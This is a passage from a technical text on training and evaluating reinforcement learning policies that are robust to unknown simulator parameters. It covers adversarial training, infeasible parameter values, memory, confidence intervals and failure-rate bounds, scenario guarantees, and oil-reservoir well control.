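Treede's *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters* reports more mixed results for EPOpt on the ball-balancing task. The cautious policy it produced coped well when the ball was hard to keep stable, but could not solve the task with strong friction. A policy trained against an adversary had the opposite strengths. Compared with an ordinary policy, which was already quite robust, each method improved robustness in some parameter ranges and reduced it in others.

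### Training against an adversary

To maximise the worst-case return, a program has to keep finding the conditions that the current policy handles worst. Adversarial training does this with a second learner, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's return. The adversary can choose the parameter value or disturb the system directly. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the adversary adds its own signal to the policy's actions, at up to a quarter of their maximum strength.

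Training against a single adversary can produce a policy that handles only that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while the adversary blows wind from the north. The robot can learn to lean north all the time, and it may fall when the wind stops or turns. In their experiments, policies trained against one adversary did very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one picked at random for each episode, generally still performed well.

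They also tested the policies on eight held-out settings for each robot, with different combinations of high and low friction on its body parts. The table shows the average returns:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation or adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
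| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, but it had the advantage of training on varied mass and friction, while the adversaries could only disturb the actions. Training with several adversaries avoided domain randomisation's failure on HalfCheetah and nearly matched its performance on Hopper. These results are averages over the eight settings, so they do not show which method has the best worst-case performance.

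### Impossible parameter values

Worst-case training breaks down if the range includes a value that no policy can handle. Suppose the walking robot could also meet a sixth friction value, so low that every policy scores 0. The worst case is now 0 for all three policies, so the objective can't be used to rank them. The means all fall by a sixth, which leaves their order unchanged. The tail average is also affected, because if 5% of the values are impossible and EPOpt trains on the worst tenth, about half of its training episodes use values that no policy can handle.

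The damage is greater when a policy loses more points by trying than by giving up. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava on which the policy has to find a hidden goal. The policy loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into the lava loses 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary can put the goal in the lava, where the policy cannot reach it without incurring the penalty. Searching the platform until time runs out then loses 20 points, so the best response is to jump into the lava immediately. Worst-case training produced this behaviour. Domain randomisation did too, because most of the possible goals were in the lava.

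Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, penalises the adversary for choosing impossible values. The designer sets a threshold $\lambda$ for the return that a well-adapted policy should be able to reach. A value is feasible if $J^*(\xi)$, the best return achievable on that value, is at least $\lambda$. The policy then maximises, and the adversary minimises,

$$U(\pi,\xi)=\begin{cases}J(\pi,\xi) & \text{if } J^*(\xi)\ge\lambda,\\ C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

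where $C$ is a large positive number. An impossible value now gives the policy a high score, so the adversary avoids it. In Lava World, a threshold of −10 excludes all the goals in the lava.

In each round, the program draws three random parameter values and trains a separate policy on each to estimate $J^*(\xi)$, the achievable return. It also trains a new main policy against the adversary's current mixture of values. It then finds the mixture of policies and the mixture of values that are best responses to each other. The result is a set of policies with probabilities, from which the user draws one at the start of each episode.

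FARR had the best worst-case return on the feasible values in Lava World and generally did well on three simulated robots pushed by random forces. The test favoured it, though, because FARR trained with the same threshold that defined the test set, while the other methods had no access to it. FARR also needs an additional training run for every candidate value, and if that run fails on a hard but solvable value, FARR wrongly treats the value as infeasible. If the real system turns out to be infeasible, the policy will not have been trained to limit the damage.

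### What the policy can learn about a hidden parameter

Because the parameter value $\xi$ is hidden from the policy, the same observation can require different actions. A box at rest looks the same whether it is heavy or light, but the heavy one needs a harder push. The full state is the pair $(s_t,\xi)$, and the policy observes only $s_t$ or part of it, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

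*Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2025) looks for the best policy that depends on the history of the episode, because the system's responses contain information about the parameter. It uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Memory cannot lower the best achievable return, because a policy can always ignore it, but a network with memory may be harder to train.

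Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with a game in which a policy has to name the item of clothing in a picture. The policy loses a point for each wrong guess and then guesses again on the same picture. A standard algorithm learns a fixed answer for each picture. If that answer is wrong on a new picture, the policy repeats it until the episode ends. A version that rules out wrong answers performed equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

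Suppose an agent must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and the picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. Guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" averages 0.2 wrong guesses. A memoryless policy that always guesses "shirt" never finishes if the picture is a coat. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so it chooses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses.

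The picture in this game determines the answer, so nothing is hidden. The uncertainty comes from having seen too few pictures in training, and Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. The same can happen in domain randomisation when a policy trains on only a few parameter values. Even a policy that receives $\xi$ as an input may choose poor actions at an unfamiliar value, so it can still benefit from adjusting its behaviour after mistakes.

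Another option is to estimate the parameter explicitly. In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) train an LSTM network to predict the hidden parameter from the states and actions so far. The simulator supplies the correct answer during training. The policy receives the estimate as an additional input, and so does a learned model of the environment that the program uses to generate practice episodes. They compared this method with others on five tasks after two million training steps:

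| Method | Walker | Pendulum | Throwing | Sorting | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 80 | 470 | 707 | 230 | 546 |
| Soft actor-critic, no memory | 475 | 455 | 946 | 75 | 393 |
| DreamerV2, memory | 716 | 289 | 706 | 168 | 488 |
| PrivilegedDreamer, memory and estimate | 766 | 563 | 789 | 555 | 670 |

The estimate helped most in the sorting task, where the robot has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so a policy must infer the mass to determine the target. In the throwing task, the memoryless soft actor-critic did best. A policy has only a few steps to estimate the ball's mass in that task, and Byrd and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model build up over the ball's flight.

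The table does not isolate the effect of memory, because the methods also learn in different ways, two million steps were probably too few for PPO, and each method had only three training runs. A better comparison is with a version of DreamerV2 that derives an estimate from its existing memory and passes it to the policy. This version averaged 473 over the five tasks, the same as plain DreamerV2, while PrivilegedDreamer averaged 669. The difference seems to come from the quality of the estimate. PrivilegedDreamer came within 5% of the true value after a few steps, whereas the version without a separate estimator took more than 500 steps in the point-mass task. Byrd and colleagues give only one range per parameter, so it is unclear how well the estimator works on values outside the training range.

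### When the first action is always the same

Memory cannot help with the first action, because the policy has not yet observed any response. This is why, for the reservoir with a production well in each corner, Dixit and ElSheikh fixed the first action to open all the wells equally.

They argue that the policy would otherwise learn the first action that suits whichever training field offers the highest return. That action would be wrong for fields where the water flows differently.

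This explanation does not fit a policy that maximises the mean return. Suppose two fields are equally likely, and each first action leads to the following returns if the policy acts optimally afterwards:

| First action | Field A | Field B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the left wells | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Favour the right wells | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Open all wells equally | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The optimal policy opens the wells equally, even though this is not the best action on either field. By Dixit and ElSheikh's argument, the policy would instead favour one side, because that gives the highest single return. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best action under uncertainty can be suboptimal in every possible environment.

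Fixing the first action cannot raise the optimum either. The policies that start with equal openings are a subset of all policies, so

$$\max_{\pi:\,a_0=\text{equal}}J_p(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}J_p(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal if opening the wells equally is the best compromise. Equal openings may be close to the best compromise in this reservoir, because the wells are symmetrical and every corner is equally likely to have permeable rock around it. However, an uneven first action might reveal more about the field, and equal openings could be a poor first action in a less symmetrical reservoir.

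Fixing the first action may still make training easier. At the first step, the value network predicts the same return for every field, so an episode on an easy field makes the first action look good whatever it was. Leaving that action out of training removes this noise. Dixit and ElSheikh report no run in which the policy chose its own first action in this reservoir, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A designer can measure it by training several policies each way and comparing their validation returns. If the policies that choose their own first action do clearly worse, the likely cause is training, because they could also have chosen to open the wells equally.

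Getting information earlier could help more. The fixed step lasts five of the episode's 25 simulated days. In Dixit and ElSheikh's model the fluid is incompressible, so the well pressures reflect the permeability as soon as the wells open. A much shorter test with equal openings would therefore give the policy different observations for different fields and leave it in control for almost the whole episode. In a real reservoir the test would have to last longer because the pressures take time to settle.

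## Scoring the policy and stating the uncertainty

After training, the designer freezes the policy and runs it on the test values. The usual score is the average return, but a policy can have a high average and still fail on some test values. The average also needs a margin of error, because other test values, other episodes or another training run would have given a different number.

### Choosing the measures

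The table gives made-up returns for two walking policies at five equally likely friction values. Regret is again the return of the reference solution (the best controls found for that friction value) minus the policy's return.

| Friction | Policy P | Policy Q | Reference solution | Regret of P | Regret of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 350 | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 690 | 600 | 700 | 10 | 100 |
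| 0.6 | 880 | 740 | 900 | 20 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 940 | 780 | 950 | 10 | 170 |
| 1.0 | 990 | 800 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Mean | 710 | 654 | 790 | 80 | 136 |

Policy P has the higher mean, although it fails almost completely at a friction of 0.2. Policy Q falls furthest below the reference solution at high friction, where the gap is 200 points. The raw returns are misleading here because Q's lowest return is at 0.2, where even the reference solution scores only 400.

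Mean regret ranks policies in the same order as mean return because every policy is compared with the same reference solution. Regret is more useful than return for assessing performance at a single parameter value or in the worst case, and for comparing test sets of different difficulty.

A policy may be unable to reach zero regret, because the reference solution is optimised for a known parameter value and the policy isn't given that value. In the earlier example with two reservoir fields, the best possible policy earned 8 on each field, while the right first action for a known field earned 10. The reference is only the best result the optimiser found, so a negative regret means the optimiser failed to find a better solution.

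A failure rate is often clearer than a return if the designer defines failure before the test. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained policies to balance a pole on a cart and tested them on a grid of 171 combinations of pole length and cart mass. Their method had the lowest failure rate, with no falls at most settings. Its total cost was slightly higher than that of two rival methods because the pole stayed up longer, which left more time for costs to accumulate.

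Han and colleagues published their results as heat maps, which show where a policy fails. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same and added a summary number for cases where nobody knows how much the real system varies. They tested the policy on wider and wider distributions and computed the area under the curve of mean return against width. A single number is convenient for ranking methods, but this one gives unlikely widths as much weight as likely ones.

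The mean over the worst tenth of values shows how bad the bad cases are. *Fast and Robust* (2025) reports it alongside the average for a method that selects training values. The method matched ordinary random sampling on average return, but on the worst tenth it beat every rival by more than 15% on all benchmarks except one. (The paper labels this measure CVaR at 0.9. In the notation of the previous section it is CVaR at 0.1.)

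Estimating a low quantile requires many test values. The lowest of 16 random values lies, on average, at about the 6th percentile, so 16 values provide little information about the 5th.

The lowest observed score tends to fall as more values are tested, so it is hard to interpret without the number of values. Noise lowers it further, just as it raised the score of the best checkpoint in the earlier example. With the same standard error of 40, the lowest of 100 averages would be about 100 points too low even if the policy did equally well on every value. Running new episodes at the value that scored lowest gives an estimate without this bias.

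Which method scores higher can depend on the measure. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on five simulated robots over a uniform grid of parameter values. It rescaled the scores so that a policy trained without randomisation scores 0 and M2TD3, a method that trains for the worst case, scores 1. Averaged over the robots, domain randomisation scored 0.52 on worst-case return and 1.68 on mean return, so it did worse than M2TD3 in the worst case but better on average. As with equal cluster weights, the mean over a uniform grid estimates the expected return only if all the values are equally likely.

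### Three sources of variation

Scores vary between parameter values, between episodes at one value, and between training runs with different random seeds. Let $\sigma_v$, $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_s$ be the corresponding standard deviations. If the designer trains $S$ policies and tests each on the same $M$ values with $E$ episodes per value, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SME}.$$

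(The formula leaves out differences between runs in which values they find hard. That term shrinks as $S$ times $M$ grows.)

| Increase in | Reduces the error from |
|---|---|
| Parameter values | values and episodes |
| Episodes per value | episodes only |
| Training runs | training runs and episodes |

For a claim about one finished policy, the training term drops out. Take $\sigma_v=100$ and $\sigma_e=200$:

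| Values | Episodes per value | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 27 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 64 | 25 | 1,600 | 13 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 6 |

Running four times as many episodes at the same 16 values barely improves the precision of the mean. For a fixed number of episodes, the mean is most precise when each episode uses a different value. A designer who also wants to know at which values the policy performs poorly needs several episodes at each.

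A claim about the training method has to account for the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma_s=60$, a single run leaves a standard error of at least 60, however large the test is. Averaging over ten runs reduces this part of the error to about 19. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, trained one policy per method and compared them on 100 held-out worlds, so it presents its results as conditional on that one training run. The comparison shows which of these policies is better, but training them again could reverse the order.

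*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured evaluation noise by retesting the same trained weights on tasks in small grid worlds. The policies' average scores barely changed, but the scores of individual runs did. Evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance between runs for policies with memory and 37% for policies without it. Replaying saved checkpoints with new random seeds changed whether the policy was judged to have learned the task in 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

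Low variation between seeds can mean that a method always fails, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out.

### The margin of error with 16 test values

Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on average over 16 independent test values, and the scores of the individual values have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error is

$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{16}}=0.02,$$

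and the 95% confidence interval is $0.80\pm2.13\times0.02$, or about $0.80\pm0.043$. The factor 2.13 comes from the t distribution with 15 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself an estimate from only 16 numbers.

More episodes at these 16 values would make each score more accurate but would not remove the variation between values. If the true standard deviation between values is 0.07 and episode noise accounts for the rest, even unlimited episodes would reduce the standard error only from 0.020 to 0.0175. Testing 64 values would halve the interval to about ±0.020.

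This interval describes the average over the distribution. The real system is a single draw, and its score can differ much more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one new value is

$$0.80\pm2.13\times0.08\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{16}}\approx0.80\pm0.18.$$

To compare two policies, the designer should test both on the same parameter values and analyse the difference in score at each one. Suppose each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 across 16 values, and the two policies' scores have a correlation of 0.9 because the same values are hard for both. The interval for the mean difference is then about ±0.019. Testing the policies on separate sets of 16 values would give about ±0.058.

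### When the policy never fails

A policy that passes on all 16 test values may still fail on others. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails on a new value. The probability of passing on $n$ independent values is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Test values, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
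|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 values without a failure, or 473 with one failure. With 16 values, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 17% to 26%.

The calculation requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, the distribution that the real system comes from. The sample size is the number of parameter values, so a hundred episodes at each of 16 values count as 16 trials. Treating them as 1,600 independent trials would wrongly give a bound of 0.19%.

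The designer also has to finalise the policy before the test. A policy with a 17% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing on all 16 test values. If the designer tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) adds the failures found in verification to the training scenarios, retrains the policy and restarts verification from scratch. Its guarantee covers only the final policy. New test values prevent the policy from fitting the old ones, but repeated attempts still give a bad policy more chances to pass. A strict designer would therefore demand higher confidence at each attempt.

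A test set with one value from each cluster does not consist of independent draws from the deployment distribution. Suppose one of 16 clusters contains 40% of the distribution, the policy fails on half of that cluster, and it passes everywhere else. Its true failure rate is 20%. It would pass on 16 independent draws only 3% of the time, but on one random member of each cluster it would pass half the time. The designer would then report a false bound of 17%. (If all the clusters were equally likely and the members were random, the bound would hold, but k-means clusters rarely have equal sizes.)

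One value per cluster also gives no estimate of the variation within clusters. With at least two random test values in each, the designer can compute the standard error of the average weighted by cluster share:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{w_c^2\,s_c^2}{m_c}},$$

where $w_c$ is the cluster's share of the distribution, $s_c$ the standard deviation of the scores within it, and $m_c$ its number of test values.

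### Guarantees for a new environment

The zero-failure bound assumes that the designer knows for certain whether the policy passes on each value. When episodes are random, the designer can only estimate this. Schnitzer and colleagues' 2024 method combines the uncertainty about each environment with the uncertainty from sampling only some environments.

The method applies to systems with a finite number of states. The parameter value determines the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and does not know the distribution of parameter values. The procedure is:

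1. Sample environments and split them into a training set and a verification set. In most of their tests, Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 for each.
2. Train a policy on the training set by any method.
3. Record many trajectories in each verification environment and count how often each action led to each state. If an action led to a state in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the estimated probability is 0.9, with a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 0.92. The method uses wider intervals, so that all the intervals for one environment are correct together with a probability of at least 99.99%.
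4. Compute the policy's performance under the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals. This is a lower bound on its performance in that environment.
5. Take the lowest of these lower bounds as the guaranteed performance, and calculate the risk that a new environment falls below it.

Step 5 uses scenario optimisation, which solves a problem for a random sample of conditions and bounds the probability that a new condition violates the solution. Here, the solution is the policy's lowest performance across the sampled environments. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains the two probabilities in such a guarantee: the probability that a new case violates the solution, and the confidence that this probability is below the stated bound.

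If the designer knew the exact performance in each of 300 environments, the zero-failure formula would apply. At 99% confidence, the risk would be at most $1-0.01^{1/300}$, or 1.5%. But each lower bound has up to a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the probability that all 300 are correct may be only 97%, which is not enough for a 99% guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only $K$ of the $N$ lower bounds to be correct. The bound on the risk, $\varepsilon$, solves

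$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N,\varepsilon)\le N-K\big]=\eta-\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N,1-\gamma)<K\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(N,q)$ is the number of times that an event with probability $q$ occurs in $N$ independent trials, $\gamma=0.0001$ is the chance that a lower bound is wrong, and $\eta=0.01$ is the error probability that 99% confidence allows. The left side is the probability that at most $N-K$ of the $N$ environments fall below the guarantee when the risk is $\varepsilon$. The right side is the error probability that remains after allowing for wrong lower bounds.

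With $K=299$, the equation gives a risk of 2.2%. Schnitzer and colleagues report 2.7%, close to the result for $K=298$.

In one of their tests, which has 15 uncertain parameters, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The drone's lowest true success probability in the verification environments was 0.711, and the guarantee was 0.710. The designer can raise the guarantee by discarding the lowest scores, but this also raises the risk. The table shows the results for the five systems with 300 verification environments, each checked on 1,000 new ones. The last column gives the expected risk if the designer knows every performance exactly. For example, if no scores are discarded, a new environment has a 1 in 301 chance of being the worst of all 301.

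| Scores discarded | Bound on the risk | Observed risk | Average expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1.6–3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 2.6–5.7% | 3.7% |

The observed risks are close to these averages, so most of the gap between 0.3% and 2.7% comes from requiring 99% confidence, which must also allow for unlucky samples.

A valid guarantee can be too low to be useful. For a simulated exploration vehicle, one policy had a guaranteed success probability of 0.777 and another had 0.0002, both with the same 2.7% bound on the risk. To judge how much a policy could still improve, Schnitzer and colleagues also computed the best policy for each verification environment separately. The lowest score among these specialised policies is an upper limit on any single policy's worst-case performance across those environments.

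The method needs up to a million trajectories per environment. It also has to divide its overall confidence level among all the unknown transitions, so its guarantees weaken as the model grows. When several transitions depend on the same parameters, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) combines their data to get stronger guarantees from the same number of samples.

### Guarantees from episodes alone

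Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a model of the transitions. They run $m$ episodes in each of $n$ sampled environments and calculate a lower confidence bound on the policy's average performance in each. The user chooses a required performance before the test. The method counts how many lower bounds fall below this requirement and uses a similar equation to bound the share of new environments in which the policy would fail to meet it.

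For a return between $a$ and $b$, the simplest lower bound is the observed average minus

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}},$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With returns from 0 to 1,000 and $\beta=0.0001$, this subtracts 215 points after 100 episodes and 68 after 1,000. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance. If the standard deviation is 50, it subtracts only about 30 points after 1,000 episodes, although with 100 it is worse than the simple bound.

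The number of sampled environments limits the guarantee, even if the policy passes in all of them. With the published settings, which include 99% overall confidence, the strongest guarantee the equation can give is success in at least 80% of new environments from a sample of 50, and at least 93% from a sample of 200.

The 2026 paper includes tests on two simulated running robots, with mass and body size scaled by random factors between about 0.37 and 2.7. The guarantees held in every test and came close to results from ten million episodes per environment. In a small grid world, the guarantees were tighter than the 2024 method's for the same data, and by a wider margin in a larger version. The robots' policies received mass and size as inputs, but the calculation works for any fixed policy because it uses only the episode scores.

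These guarantees cover average performance in a new environment, which suits a robot that will work in the same warehouse for months. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the designer needs a guarantee for the next episode. Standard bounds can then use only one episode per sampled environment, because episodes from the same environment are not independent.

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) approximates performance across the parameter space with a fitted function. Its scenario guarantee is a theorem that limits how often large errors occur, but its experiments use an empirical substitute for the version with the formal guarantee.

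### How many training runs

The t interval for a mean over few training runs is very wide. Its half-width is 9 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with twenty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method 20 times on eight tasks and found that the half-width fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first runs had similar results by chance. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 runs because training occasionally failed altogether.

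Recent papers differ widely in how many runs they use. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* uses 30 per method and task and reports the median and interquartile range. The interquartile range describes the spread between runs, not the uncertainty of the median. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 50 runs for neural networks and 350 for small problems that train quickly. For the small problems, it calculates final scores exactly, so those intervals reflect only variation between training runs.

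Many papers compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping (resampling) the training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this particularly for scores that combine several tasks. Resampling only the test cases gives intervals that are too narrow for a claim about the method, because all the cases share one trained policy. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) therefore resamples the training seeds first and then the test cases within each seed. It used only three seeds, which can be resampled in ten distinct combinations, so its intervals are approximate.

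In domain randomisation, designers usually test every trained policy on the same parameter values. When they do, they should resample the values once per repetition and use that selection for all the policies. Drawing a separate selection for each policy would treat the shared values as if they were drawn independently for each policy, which makes the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when all runs succeed or all fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) then uses the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. If none of 50 training runs succeeds, the Wilson interval for the success rate of a new run is 0% to 7.1%. The zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 5.8%, because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side.

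## A full case: controlling wells in a reservoir of unknown permeability

When an oil company injects water to push oil towards its production wells, the water can rush through a channel of permeable sand and leave most of the oil behind. Engineers can counter this by restricting some wells and opening others, but the right settings depend on where the channel runs. They can measure permeability only at the wells, so they have to describe it elsewhere with a probability distribution.

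Here the permeability field is the parameter value, and an episode is the productive life of the reservoir. The policy receives only measurements from the wells. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022) and Nasir and Durlofsky (2022) both studied this problem. Each pair drew 1,000 permeability fields and clustered them by how the fluids flowed, but the two pairs split the fields in opposite ways.

| | Dixit and ElSheikh | Nasir and Durlofsky, first example |
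|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 16 | 45 |
| Training fields | the 16 representatives | 952 other fields |
| Withheld fields | one random member of each cluster | the 45 representatives and 3 random fields |
| Decisions per episode | 5 | 7 |
| Return | share of the oil recovered | net present value |
| Simulations per training run | 60,000 | 135,000 |
| Training runs | 3 | 1 |

### A simple reservoir with sixteen training fields

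Dixit and ElSheikh used a simplified model in which water and oil flow like a single fluid. The reservoir is a square, 1,200 feet on each side, divided into 61 × 61 cells. At each time step, the simulator computes the pressure $p$ in every cell and then the flow velocity from Darcy's law, $v=-(k/\mu)\nabla p$, where $k$ is the permeability and $\mu$ the viscosity. It then moves the water along with the flow.

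The total injection rate $c$ is fixed, and the policy decides how to share it out. It gives each well a weight $w_j$ between 0.001 and 1, and producer $j$ receives the flow $q_j=c\,w_j/\sum_i w_i$, where the sum covers all the producers. The injectors share the flow in the same way. The return is

$$R=\frac1V\int_0^T\sum_j q_j(t)\,\big[1-s_j(t)\big]\,dt,$$

where $V$ is the volume of the pores in the rock and $s_j$ is the fraction of water at producer $j$. This is the recovery factor, the share of the original oil that the wells produce.

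In the first test case, 31 injectors line the left edge of the reservoir and 31 producers line the right. A straight channel, about 1,800 times as permeable as the surrounding rock, crosses the reservoir at a random position. A good policy restricts the wells near the channel's ends. The second case is the earlier example with a producer in each corner and smoothly varying permeability. A good policy there directs water to the quadrants it has not been reaching.

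The fluid is incompressible, so the wells cannot produce more oil than the volume of water they inject. In the first case they inject one pore volume over 125 days, so perfect control could in principle recover all the oil. In the second they inject 0.7 pore volumes over 25 days, which caps the recovery factor at 70%. Raw recovery factors from the two cases are therefore not comparable.

The policy observes the pressure at every well and the water fraction at every producer, a total of 93 numbers in the first case and 9 in the second. In the second case, the policy acts only from the second step because of the first-action problem described earlier. Dixit and ElSheikh trained policies with PPO and with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a related algorithm that does not clip its updates.

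The reference solutions came from running differential evolution separately on each held-out field. This search method keeps a population of control schedules and repeatedly combines them into new candidates. Both algorithms' returns on the held-out fields, averaged over three training runs, came close to the average return of these solutions. A policy trained on only one of the 16 fields did poorly on the held-out fields. The paper shows recovery factors only in graphs, so it gives no numbers for these gaps.

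Another PPO policy received the water fraction in all 3,721 cells and did about as well as the policies that received only well data. Dixit and ElSheikh conclude that well data are enough in this problem. But the map of water fractions leaves out the pressures, which also respond to the permeability of rock that the water has not yet reached. The policy with the map therefore had more information about water but less about pressure than the others, so the comparison does not show how well a policy with complete information would do.

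### Tuning against the reference

Dixit and ElSheikh tuned both algorithms so that the average held-out return converged to the range of the reference solutions. The held-out fields therefore served as a validation set, and there was no separate test set. Because they tuned for the same result they report, it shows that good hyperparameters exist for these 16 fields but does not give an unbiased estimate of performance on other fields.

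The bias is probably modest. Tuning a few hyperparameters gives much less room to fit 16 particular fields than training the thousands of weights in a network, and the program never updated the weights on those fields. The policies may well do almost as well on new fields. Testing this on 300 new fields would take 300 simulations, or 0.5% of one training run. Computing reference solutions for all 300 would take far too many simulations, but the designer could compare the policy with equally open wells on all of them and compute regret for a few.

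Tuning is less of a concern for the comparison with the fixed-setting policy, where the graphs show a clear difference. But Dixit and ElSheikh trained that policy on only one field, using hyperparameters chosen for training on 16. A field with its channel in the middle might have produced a better policy than one with its channel at the edge.

The comparison of computing requirements is inconsistent. According to the text, differential evolution optimised the controls for all 16 held-out fields, but the calculation multiplies by 9.

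| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, 9 fields (published) | 2,058,750 | 135,000 |
| Differential evolution, 16 fields | 3,660,000 | 240,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 3 runs | 180,000 | 180,000 |

In the second case, the number of fields determines which method appears to need fewer simulations. The totals also measure different things, because differential evolution produces a schedule for each known field, while one training run of 60,000 simulations produces a policy for any field in the distribution. However, the reinforcement learning total leaves out the trial runs used for tuning.

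### Training on a coarse grid first

In their follow-up study, Dixit and ElSheikh tried to reduce the cost of training by starting with a less detailed simulator. They kept the design with 1,000 fields, 16 clusters and three training runs, and replaced the second reservoir with one that has seven injectors and 14 producers. For the first reservoir, the method works as follows:

1. Merge neighbouring cells to reduce the grid from 61 × 61 to 15 × 15, and train the policy there.
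2. Move to a 30 × 30 grid when the return has almost stopped changing for 25 updates in a row, or when the episode limit for that grid runs out.
3. Apply the same rule before moving to the full grid, and again to decide when to stop.

The policy has the same inputs and outputs on every grid, and the program translates between the grids. The coarsest grid has only a sixteenth as many cells as the full grid, but an episode on it still takes 37% as long.

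The coarse simulator also gives different results. It replaces the permeabilities of merged cells with their harmonic mean, which is dominated by the lowest values. If half of a merged cell lies in the channel (245 millidarcies) and half outside it (0.14 millidarcies), the mean is 0.28 millidarcies, so the edges of the channel almost disappear. Returns are lower on the coarse grids than on the full grid, and the final stage is necessary because a policy trained only on the coarse grids has learned to control a somewhat different reservoir.

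The learned policies recovered on average about 12% more than equally open wells in the first reservoir and about 25% more in the second. On the held-out fields, the coarse-to-fine policies performed about as well as policies trained only on the full grid. The next table shows the computation each schedule required, in equivalent full-grid episodes.

| Schedule | First reservoir | Second reservoir |
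|---|---|---|
| Full grid only | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Equal numbers of episodes on each grid | 46,264 | 92,657 |
| Move on when the return levels off | 28,907 | 36,618 |

The last, adaptive schedule cut simulation compute by 61% and 76%, but not all of this saving comes from the coarse grids. The schedule could also stop as soon as the return levelled off, while the full-grid run had to complete a preset number of episodes. The schedule with equal numbers of episodes ran as many episodes as the full-grid run, so its 38% saving in both reservoirs comes from coarse grids alone. Measuring how much more the adaptive schedule saves would require applying the same stopping rule to the full-grid run. Dixit and ElSheikh also warn that the savings depend heavily on settings they tuned by hand.

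### Withholding the representatives

Nasir and Durlofsky used a more realistic simulator, with separate oil and water phases, five producers and four injectors. In the simulated reservoirs, channels of permeable sand wind through less permeable mud. The wells run at fixed pressures for the first 200 days, so the policy has data when it makes its first decision. The policy then sets the pressures of all nine wells every 200 days, seven times in all. Its inputs are flow rates, pressures and the share of water in each producer's output, with simulated measurement errors. The network is a transformer, which can use the whole history of these measurements.

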